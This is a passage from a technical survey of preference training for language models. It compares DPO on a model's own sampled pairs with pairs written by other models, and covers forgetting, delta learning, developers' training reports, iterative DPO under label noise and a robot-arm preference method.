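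Dropping the pairs with correct rejected answers would be simpler than using reversed pairs, but every remaining pair would still train the model toward the gold style. At the same learning rate, the best checkpoint reached 56.1% on QuALITY with this filter, 56.0% with ordinary DPO and 59.2% with the reversed pairs. The model had scored 56.2% before any preference training.

That gain looks less secure over three random seeds. The best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, but the final ones averaged only 56.8%, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint on the test questions themselves. Results were much clearer on AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club in a given year:

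| Model | Share of rejected answers that were wrong | Correct before preference training | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where the fewest rejected answers were wrong, as expected if the explanation is correct. These runs used one seed each, but the differences are large.

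As a side effect, reversed pairs reward the model's own longer style, and the average answer on QuALITY grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint. By the end of training, 14% of answers repeated text until they reached the length limit. An early version never ended its answers, because reversing a pair also lowered the probability of the token that ends the gold answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed this by leaving that token out of the loss.

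In the experiments, sampling only the rejected response from the reference model offered no protection against the problem. The experiments did not include pairs in which the model wrote both responses, so they don't show whether such pairs would have avoided the problem with fewer resources.

### Why a model's own samples should change it less

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some copies to imitate correct answers from outside sources, and others using GRPO without a KL penalty, a method that keeps sampling from the current model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs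 each method achieved between learning and forgetting. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell with imitation but barely changed with GRPO.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models. They averaged the divergence over the original model's responses, whereas the penalty in DPO's objective averages over the trained model's. Averaging over the trained model's responses predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, explaining 93% of the variation.

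A small example shows why training a model on its own samples should cause less drift. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, correctly in everyday words 40% of the time and correctly in formal words 10% of the time. Training then raises its accuracy to 90%. If it learns from its own correct answers, the two wordings keep their four-to-one ratio, ending at 72% everyday and 18% formal. If it learns from a writer who prefers formal words, it might end at 18% everyday and 72% formal. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.51 in the first and 0.93 in the second.

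Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. Under some assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model closest to its starting point. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the extra drift caused by changing the relative probabilities of right answers, or of wrong ones. The model it studies learns from a better-informed version of itself, so even a closely related teacher can add drift. A judge that strongly prefers one wording among equally correct answers could cause the same drift in training on reference-sampled pairs.

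Unlike imitation, GRPO uses fresh samples and lowers the probability of bad answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the science questions. Reinforcement learning that learned only from correct samples forgot as little as GRPO. *SimPO*, which lowers the probability of rejected responses but here used fixed pairs from outside sources, behaved like imitation. The source of the samples therefore mattered more than lowering the probability of bad answers. None of the four methods used pairs sampled once from the starting model, which is the case that matters most for reference sampling.

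Two further results show that fixed data need not cause forgetting. For the small network, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, training on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

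### From refreshed samples to samples drawn once

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, did test samples drawn once. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety tests. One version imitated correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, another imitated the starting model's own correct answers, and a third used GRPO. The losses for the two smallest models, in percentage points, were:

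| Model and training task | Llama-3.3-70B's answers | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO, own answers refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

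Training the model to imitate its own answers caused less forgetting than training it to imitate the larger model's in only three of the six cases. On average, the model lost 17 points with its own answers and 21 with the larger model's, compared with less than 1 with GRPO. Using the model's own answers reduced forgetting only slightly when the samples stayed fixed.

Chen and colleagues then kept the imitation loss but had the model write new answers before each pass through the prompts. Two Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU matched their accuracy with Llama-3.3-70B's answers and forgot little or nothing. Models trained with GRPO also forgot little in most cases when its KL penalty was removed. So did models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning method that lacks GRPO's comparison among samples. These results suggest that the main protection against forgetting is training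 on new answers from the model as it trains.

The theory doesn't predict such heavy forgetting from training on a model's own answers, because filtering them for correctness should give a target close to the starting model. The trained models moved well past that target. After IFEval training, the KL divergence of Llama-3.2-1B was 52 when it trained on a fixed set of its own answers and 2.6 when it trained with GRPO. Training repeatedly on a fixed set can keep concentrating a model's probability on particular wordings, and nothing in the data corrects this.

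Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh samples with a simulation in which old knowledge and a new task form separate peaks in the model's distribution. Imitation stretched the distribution toward the new target and drew probability away from the old peak. Training on the model's own current samples mostly moved the peak nearest to the target. This protected old knowledge less when the target was far away, and not at all when the model had only one peak.

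Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after it was trained to imitate Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the arithmetic puzzles. When models imitated their own answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but even after more passes over the data they were less accurate than models trained at a higher rate.

Studies from 2026 dispute how general that last result is. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) tested distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, and varied which model wrote the text while keeping the objective and learning rate fixed. Training on the student's own samples gave no consistent advantage in accuracy or forgetting. With one of the two objectives tested, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting with little loss of accuracy. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) criticizes earlier comparisons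 because they often fixed the training recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. Shenfeld and colleagues' work partly answers this criticism, because they searched a wide range of settings and still found an advantage for fresh samples.

Drawing samples only once also did much less harm to other abilities in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The teacher there is the student model with extra feedback in its prompt. A model that imitated the initial teacher's successful answers averaged 41.4 on tests of other abilities, compared with 42.4 for the method that kept sampling from the student. The gap was wider on the programming task, at 42.7% against 48.8%.

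### How well drift predicts forgetting

Reference sampling is not a dependable protection against forgetting, because drift and forgetting are less closely linked than *RL's Razor* suggests. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, training on the larger model's answers produced three times as much divergence as training on its own answers, but slightly less forgetting.

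*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance between sets of responses and found almost identical drift, 0.0109, in two trained models. The model that imitated fixed examples kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own samples kept 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the text a model trains on can affect how much it forgets, even when the total drift is the same.

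The prompts on which researchers measure drift also matter. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a model's drift on an earlier task sets an upper limit on how much of that task it can forget. Keeping the model close to its starting point on new prompts gives the same protection only if those prompts resemble the old ones. DPO compares the trained model with the reference only on its training prompts, so training on reference-sampled pairs about cooking, for example, does little to prevent drift on programming.

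### Forgetting under DPO

The imitation experiments probably overstate the danger for DPO, which usually causes little forgetting regardless of who wrote the pairs. *CapTrack* (2026) compared DPO with instruction fine-tuning under matched training conditions and found that DPO preserved more of a model's existing abilities. *Thomson* (2026), a report from model builders, describes the same contrast, although its preference data came from outside the trained model. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY experiment, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 6.3 points during the further pretraining and by 0.8 points during style-debiased DPO. The general preference pairs in the mixture may partly explain the smaller drop during DPO.

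*CroCo* compares writers more directly by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs from aya-3B, another multilingual model, and keeping everything else the same. The borrowed pairs caused no catastrophic forgetting, but their gain was at most 1.7 points and often zero, much less than the gain from the model's own pairs. *CroCo* attributes the smaller gain to which model wrote the pairs and not to the quality of the text, although the two are hard to separate when the writers are different models.

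*Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) tested the case missing from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. It used DPO and *SimPO* to train models on pairs they had written before training. A verifier and a language model chose between the responses. Both methods did worse across the benchmarks than supervised fine-tuning on answers adapted to the model's own distribution. Fine-tuning on the adapted answers also caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the original ones. Training on text close to the model's own writing therefore helped, and the benefit didn't require a preference loss.

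General benchmarks can also miss the loss of preferences the model has learned. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies models trained with DPO twice, on different preferences. For each pair from the first stage, it measures how much the second stage shrinks the gap between the per-token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It then sorts the pairs by how confident the model had been, because the average gap could stay the same while the model becomes more confident on easy pairs and reverses its choice on hard ones.

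## Reports from model builders, over one round and several

Organisations that release a model often publish a technical report on how they trained it. Each report describes one training history in detail, usually without a control. Developers seldom train the same model again on pairs from a different writer, so readers can't credit a good final score to the source of the pairs. The reports still record what practitioners choose and why, and some of those choices have prompted controlled experiments.

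Five models give an idea of the range. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 100-billion-parameter model built for Japanese. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) summarises the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a family of fully open models, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *OffSeeker* describes a research agent, and *Thomson* describes a model that Thomson Reuters made by training open Qwen models further for legal, tax and news work.

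| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the labels | New samples for a later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B, own pairs | Best of eight from the model | Worst of the same eight | Open language model or reward model | Yes |
| PLaMo-100B, SPIN pairs | Answer from the fine-tuning data | The model's answer | The writer | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Best from a pool that includes 70-billion-parameter models | Lower-scoring response from the pool | GPT-4o | No |
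| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | The writer | No |
| OffSeeker | The model's two best attempts | Its two worst attempts | Language model | No |
| Thomson, general stage | Best from a pool of open models | Runner-up, or the model's own response | Language model | No |
| Thomson, agent stage | Completion from one of several open models | Another completion at the same point | The writer, a rule or a factuality judge | No |

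Only the OffSeeker developers relied entirely on pairs sampled from the reference model. SPIN, a 2024 self-play method, uses no judge and assumes that the answer in the fine-tuning data is better than the model's own. Wang and colleagues' safety tests and Yamamoto and Kawahara's factual tests showed that this assumption can fail badly. Abe and colleagues combined SPIN pairs with public preference data and pairs in which PLaMo-100B wrote both answers, but did not report what each part contributed.

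### Training on a model's best and worst attempts

The OffSeeker developers published scores from before and after DPO, which makes theirs the most informative of these reports on reference sampling:

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
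| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

All six scores rose, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The agent already had most of its ability after fine-tuning on 33,000 research transcripts, which the developers had collected with other, proprietary models. They did not try DPO on another model's attempts, so the table shows that reference-sampled pairs can help an agent, but not whether they help more than pairs sampled from another model.

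Cost was the main reason for training offline. In a trial of online reinforcement learning, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes because the agent had to search the live web. Bursts of searches could also exceed outside services' limits.

*OffSeeker* reports a search cost of zero for its own training, but that figure seems to leave out the cost of creating the data. Each task yielded at most four pairs from at least four attempts, so the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts, all with web access. Other researchers can now train on the published pairs without running any searches, whereas every new online run has to pay for searches from the first step.

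PLaMo-100B's developers needed only prompts to build preference pairs from the model's own responses. The model's average score on a Japanese conversation test rose from 5.47 out of 10 after pretraining to 7.78 in the finished version. Between those two points, the developers ran two stages of supervised fine-tuning and two of DPO, and merged two trained models, so the contribution of the model's own pairs is unknown.

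### Pairs from a larger and a smaller model

Olmo 3 Think got worse when its developers fine-tuned it further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B. They therefore used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen half of preference pairs and took the rejected half from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about one fiftieth as many parameters. They built pairs this way for 200,000 prompts, without using a judge.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO on these pairs raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning without DPO gave 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. These are single runs. They include a control for DPO itself, which most reports lack, but none for the writer of the pairs.

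Geng and colleagues call this approach delta learning. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it already writes better than both. They illustrate this with a small experiment on bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 such headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference gave 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1.

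The jump to 81.1 also shows how far DPO can extrapolate when no pair contains enough headings for a judge to object.

In one test, Geng and colleagues used the reference model's own answers as the chosen ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always picking its most likely next token, and the 3-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, but imitation can't explain it, because no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write.

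The larger test replaced the Tülu 3 preference data. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, which has 8 billion parameters, and used small models to write both responses:

| Preference data | Average over eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | 63.0 |

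So pairs from two small models did as well as pairs from a pool of much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge. Having GPT-4o relabel the best of the small-model data gave 62.9, so relabeling brought no measurable gain here. In about 80% of pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better.

The researchers then formed pairs from every combination of two of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, 21 in all. The benchmark average rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen response helped little once its quality matched the trained model's level. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Different tests may explain some of the conflict, since Pan and colleagues measured AlpacaEval win rate, while most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks have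 fixed answers.

Two of the 21 combinations made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both kinds of response were far better than the trained model's own, and that DPO was therefore suppressing good behaviour.

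### Why the difference can teach more than either answer

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a student model and two teachers are each a direction in space. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$ be that cosine for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels improves it, with high probability, if the number of dimensions is large enough and

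$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, and it depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. With cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student, the signal is still positive, at 0.072, even though the student is better than both teachers. The noise, $N$, measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $N$ is usually close to zero.

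Language models may break that last condition, because two models can differ consistently in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, study this problem. Suppose some feature of style, such as bold text, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen writer's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected writer's. If the two models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the responses, will identify the chosen response with accuracy

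$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bold text 90% of the time and the smaller one 30%, guessing which model wrote a response from bold text alone is 80% accurate. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that accuracy. The problem can also be worse within a subject than the overall average suggests, because one model may use more bold text than the other in mathematics and less in conversation.

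When both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal until the judge labels the responses, so any style signal must come from the judge's preferences.

Curci and colleagues compared preference data from many models with pairs from only two, training six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data. The original data, in which a judge rated responses from many models, improved all six on average. Pairs with the chosen response from Qwen3-4B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B made three of the six worse and helped the others little or not at all. For OLMo2-1B, the model the prompts were designed for, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the Qwen3 pairs lowered it by 0.1.

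There is evidence in the training logs that the models learned a shortcut based on the writers' style. With two fixed writers, accuracy at ranking the training pairs was about 27% higher, but the finished models were worse. Qwen3-4B's response was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. The OLMo 2 writers had no such difference in length, but a classifier that used only formatting could tell one pair of them apart well on mathematics problems, and another pair of writers perfectly. The researchers did not remove these features and train again, so they have not proved that style caused the poor results.

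They tested a remedy that follows from the formula. They grouped nine models into three levels by benchmark scores and rotated them as writers of the chosen and rejected responses, still without a judge. With the average fixed pair of writers, Qwen2-1.5B gained 0.6 points and Gemma-2-2B gained 0.8. Rotating the writers raised those gains to 1.5 and 2.0. It made little difference to a fourth model, Mistral-7B, and the results stayed well below those from judged data.

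These findings conflict with Geng and colleagues' success in training the Tülu 3 and OLMo-2-7B starting models, which are about as large as the biggest models Curci and colleagues trained. Neither study used the other's combinations of writers, and the trained models and settings also differed. Delta learning evidently works for some combinations, but nobody has shown how to recognise them before training. The Olmo 3 developers relied on it alone for Olmo 3 Think because too few open models wrote out their reasoning to form a varied pool. For the version without visible reasoning, they added judged pairs from a pool of models and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

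### Own responses as mistakes to correct

The Thomson developers used preference training as a warm start to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. In the general stage, several open models answered each prompt and a language model compared the answers in pairs. The answer with the most wins became the chosen response, and the runner-up was normally the rejected one. If the answer from the model being trained ranked third or lower, the developers used it as the rejected response instead, to keep some of the data on-policy.

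This is safer than assuming that the model's own answer is worse, because the judge has to rank at least two others above it, but it doesn't remove differences in style between the writers. The judge never came from the same model family as any writer in the pool, which reduces the risk that it favours the habits of related models. The loss also includes a supervised term on the chosen response to counter likelihood displacement.

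For some prompts based on legal and other professional documents, the developers got better answers in the model's own words by giving the document to a critic model and only the question to the model in training. After each step of reasoning, the critic returned one hint, such as a missing point or a flaw to fix, and the model continued. The critic wrote none of the answer, unlike the stronger model in *InCo-DPO*, which guided the trained model by writing the first few words. The reasoning stayed close to what the model would normally write but drew on a source it had never seen. A judge with access to the document then compared these answers with unaided ones from the same model and with answers from other models.

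The agent stage targeted a failure that all the tested models shared. When asked to research a question with search tools available, they sometimes answered from memory and invented sources, typically seven false web addresses in one report. The developers cut off recorded research sessions where a search was needed and had several open models continue them. They used continuations that searched as chosen responses and those that answered without searching as rejected responses. A simple rule could assign these labels, so the developers did not need a judge.

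*Thomson* reports that the two stages together improved the model on held-out tasks, whether the developers scored one attempt or the best of several. The best-of-several score matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good responses that the model sometimes produces. After the general stage alone, scores rose 9.1% on multilingual tests and 4.5% on safety and values, but fell 2.9% on coding and 3.3% on writing. The developers did not compare this mixture with one made only from the model's own responses.

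### Reasons for each source

Builders who use their model's own outputs often mention cost, but whether this saves money depends on the alternative. Sampling from one's own model is cheaper than hiring writers or paying for a leading commercial model, but not necessarily cheaper than using responses from a small one. Geng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model for the chosen responses, which cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of that for Tülu 3. Judging can also be a large expense, even when the model writes its own pairs. The GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000.

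Developers may have to choose responses by licence rather than quality. Abe and colleagues excluded outputs from proprietary models such as GPT-4, along with any data that restricted commercial use. A model's own responses avoid this problem. The Thomson developers also kept to permissive licences, but by 2026 they could choose among strong open models, so they were no longer limited to their own model's responses.

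Another reason to use a model's own responses is that they contain the errors it actually makes. Abe and colleagues cite this as the advantage of on-policy data, and it explains why the Thomson developers used their model's weaker answers as the rejected responses. A stronger teacher may also be unavailable. *Thomson* notes that large-scale copying of another model's outputs depends on having a stronger teacher and rarely produces a student that surpasses it. In 2024, Abe and colleagues found that most open models were designed for English and wrote poor Japanese, so they used PLaMo-100B itself to translate training data.

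Builders use other models mostly for what the trained model can't yet do. An agent that always answers from memory, for instance, will never supply an example of a search. Offline data also let builders use a judge, or a stronger writer with access to an expert's marking guide, that would be too expensive to run throughout online training. They can later relabel the same responses by a better standard. For these reasons, a builder may prefer data from other models even while accepting that fresh samples from the trained model teach it more about its own mistakes.

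### What happens when the reference moves

After one round of training, a developer can have the improved model write new pairs and then train it on them. In the usual version, called iterative DPO, the improved model also becomes the new reference, so the pairs are exactly on-policy again at the start of each round. However, beta then limits only how far the model moves within a round, because training no longer measures distance from the original model.

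The formula for the best model shows how much this changes. Write $\pi_0$ for the original reference and $\pi_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds. If each round reaches its optimum and the judge's rewards stay the same, then

$$\pi_{t}(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_{t}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore end at the same place as one round at a beta of 0.033. In the earlier example with curt, adequate and thorough answers, where beta is 1, the rounds look like this:

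| | Curt | Adequate | Thorough | KL from previous model | KL from original | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – | 54% |
| Round 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 66% |
| Round 2 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 0.24 | 1.06 | 49% |
| Round 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 0.11 | 1.69 | 25% |

Drift within each round shrinks from one round to the next, but the distance from the original model keeps growing and is much larger than the three rounds' figures added together. A developer who measured only the drift within each round might conclude that training was settling down.

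This improves the model when the judge is right, but the same arithmetic also compounds any consistent bias the judge has. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, and the judge prefers the longer one 55% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum after one round gives the longer answer 88% of the time. This rises to 98% after two rounds and 99.8% after three. If the original model were kept as the reference, the optimum would stay at 88%, even with new pairs from later models. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so the bias grows more slowly, but in the same direction.

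Variety can also fall. In the example, it first rises because the original model gave so many curt answers, then drops until three quarters of the pairs contain two answers of the same kind. Drawing more samples restores contrast within pairs only while the model still produces other kinds of answers.

A moving reference isn't always harmful. It made length collapse less likely in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a program checked the answers and so introduced no stylistic bias that could build up.

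### Three rounds with noisy labels

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds of iterative DPO. The first round used existing pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each later round, the current model wrote new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. They then swapped the labels on a random share of the pairs to simulate labelling errors.

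They compared ordinary iterative DPO with a version that uses a merged model as the reference. To build it, they take a weighted average of the parameters of the models from the different rounds:

$$\theta^* = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ denotes the parameters of the model from round $t$. Training on preference pairs updates only the weights $\alpha_t$, and an extra term in the loss discourages putting all the weight on one model. The latest model still writes the pairs, so they no longer come from the reference model.

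GPT-4.1-nano compared the responses with those of the supervised model. The table gives the win rates on the helpfulness data:

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2, latest model as reference | Round 3, latest model as reference | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
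| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round, so moving the reference did not by itself make training unstable. With 10% of the labels swapped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points in the third round. That could be chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 test prompts. The evidence is stronger on UltraFeedback prompts, which were not part of the training data. On those, the win rate rose from 54.2 to 57.4 and then fell to 51.1, barely better than the supervised model.

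A separate comparison corrected for length and used GPT-4.1-nano's responses as the opponent. The score fell from 28.7 in the second round to 23.4 in the third. Increasing response length could have hidden part of the decline in the uncorrected figures, but this is hard to confirm because the comparisons used different opponents.

Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass from one reference to the next. Random errors should contribute less to this than a consistent bias. If an answer deserves to win 80% of the time, swapping 10% of labels reduces its apparent win rate to 74%, which still favours the right answer. Until half the labels are wrong, the optimum moves in the correct direction, but more slowly. The decline at 10% may instead come from limited data. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label, and once a model has learned the real preferences,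 many of those pairs have swapped labels. At 70%, most labels are wrong, so each round predictably makes the model worse.

Merging helped in the third round of every experiment, most clearly when few labels were wrong. It added 6.9 points even with clean labels, so it must do more than correct noise. It probably also helps because averaging several models keeps the reference closer to earlier rounds, which restores some of the limit on total drift. With 10% of labels swapped, a plain average reached 63.7 in the third round, while merging with trained weights reached 68.4. Results with trained weights ranged from 63.0 to 68.4 depending on the strength of the extra term, and the researchers appear to have compared settings on the same test they used for the final score.

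rDPO, a different loss that corrects for the expected rate of swapped labels, reached 65.9. Much of the improvement over ordinary iterative DPO therefore did not require merging models. However, rDPO requires an estimate of how often the judge errs, and it assumes that the errors are random.

### Repeated rounds with robots

Robots show more clearly how much a model can change by learning from its own attempts, because researchers can measure the result in centimetres. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion and flow-matching policies, which produce a robot's movements, rather than text, by refining random noise step by step.

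In their comparisons, the researchers included an iterative form of DPO in which the previous round's policy wrote the attempts and served as the reference. A diffusion policy has no convenient probability for a whole movement, so the loss uses its error at removing noise. Let $\Delta^w$ be how much that error has fallen on preferred attempts, and $\Delta^l$ how much it has risen on the others, both compared with the reference. The loss is

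$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta^w + \Delta^l)\bigr)$$

Training can lower this loss by making the policy worse at the attempts people disliked, without making it better at the ones they preferred. Rho and colleagues found that this made their repeated runs unstable. They capped $\Delta^l$ at 0.02 and added a penalty for exceeding the cap. They also limited the size of updates, averaged the policy's weights over time and kept a store of recent attempts. These changes made training much more stable, but Rho and colleagues did not publish scores without them or test each one separately. The failure closely resembles one in language models, where DPO makes rejected responses less likely without making the chosen ones more likely.

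Their own method, PrefPI, avoids pushing down rejected attempts. In each round, the current policy makes a batch of attempts and a person selects the best ones. Training then produces two versions of the policy, one fitted to the selected attempts and the other to successful attempts from all rounds so far. The next policy exaggerates the difference between them:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^{+}(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

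Here $\tau$ is an attempt, $p$ is its probability under the broad version, $p^+$ is its probability under the selected version, and $w$ sets how strongly to exaggerate. Like merging past models, keeping successes from earlier rounds in the broad version stops the latest round from entirely determining the policy.

After three rounds of 50 attempts, a real robot arm lifted an object to 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm. In simulation, the later movements hardly overlapped with the original ones. Repeated sampling can therefore reach behaviour that a single batch from the starting policy would almost never contain. This works for height because some attempts are always slightly higher than others, so each round has something to select. If a language model never solves a certain kind of problem, the judge may have no such partial successes to choose from.

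In the more aggressive simulated runs, the task completion rate fell by 20% to 30%, and on one task it ended at about 30%. The starting policy's movements on that task differed from one another by only about 1%.

Rho and colleagues tested the role of variety by training two starting policies on separate sets of demonstrations, both with an average height of 15 cm. One set ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other from 14 to 16 cm. After repeated rounds, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm and still completed more than 85% of its tasks, while the other reached about 20 cm and completed roughly half.
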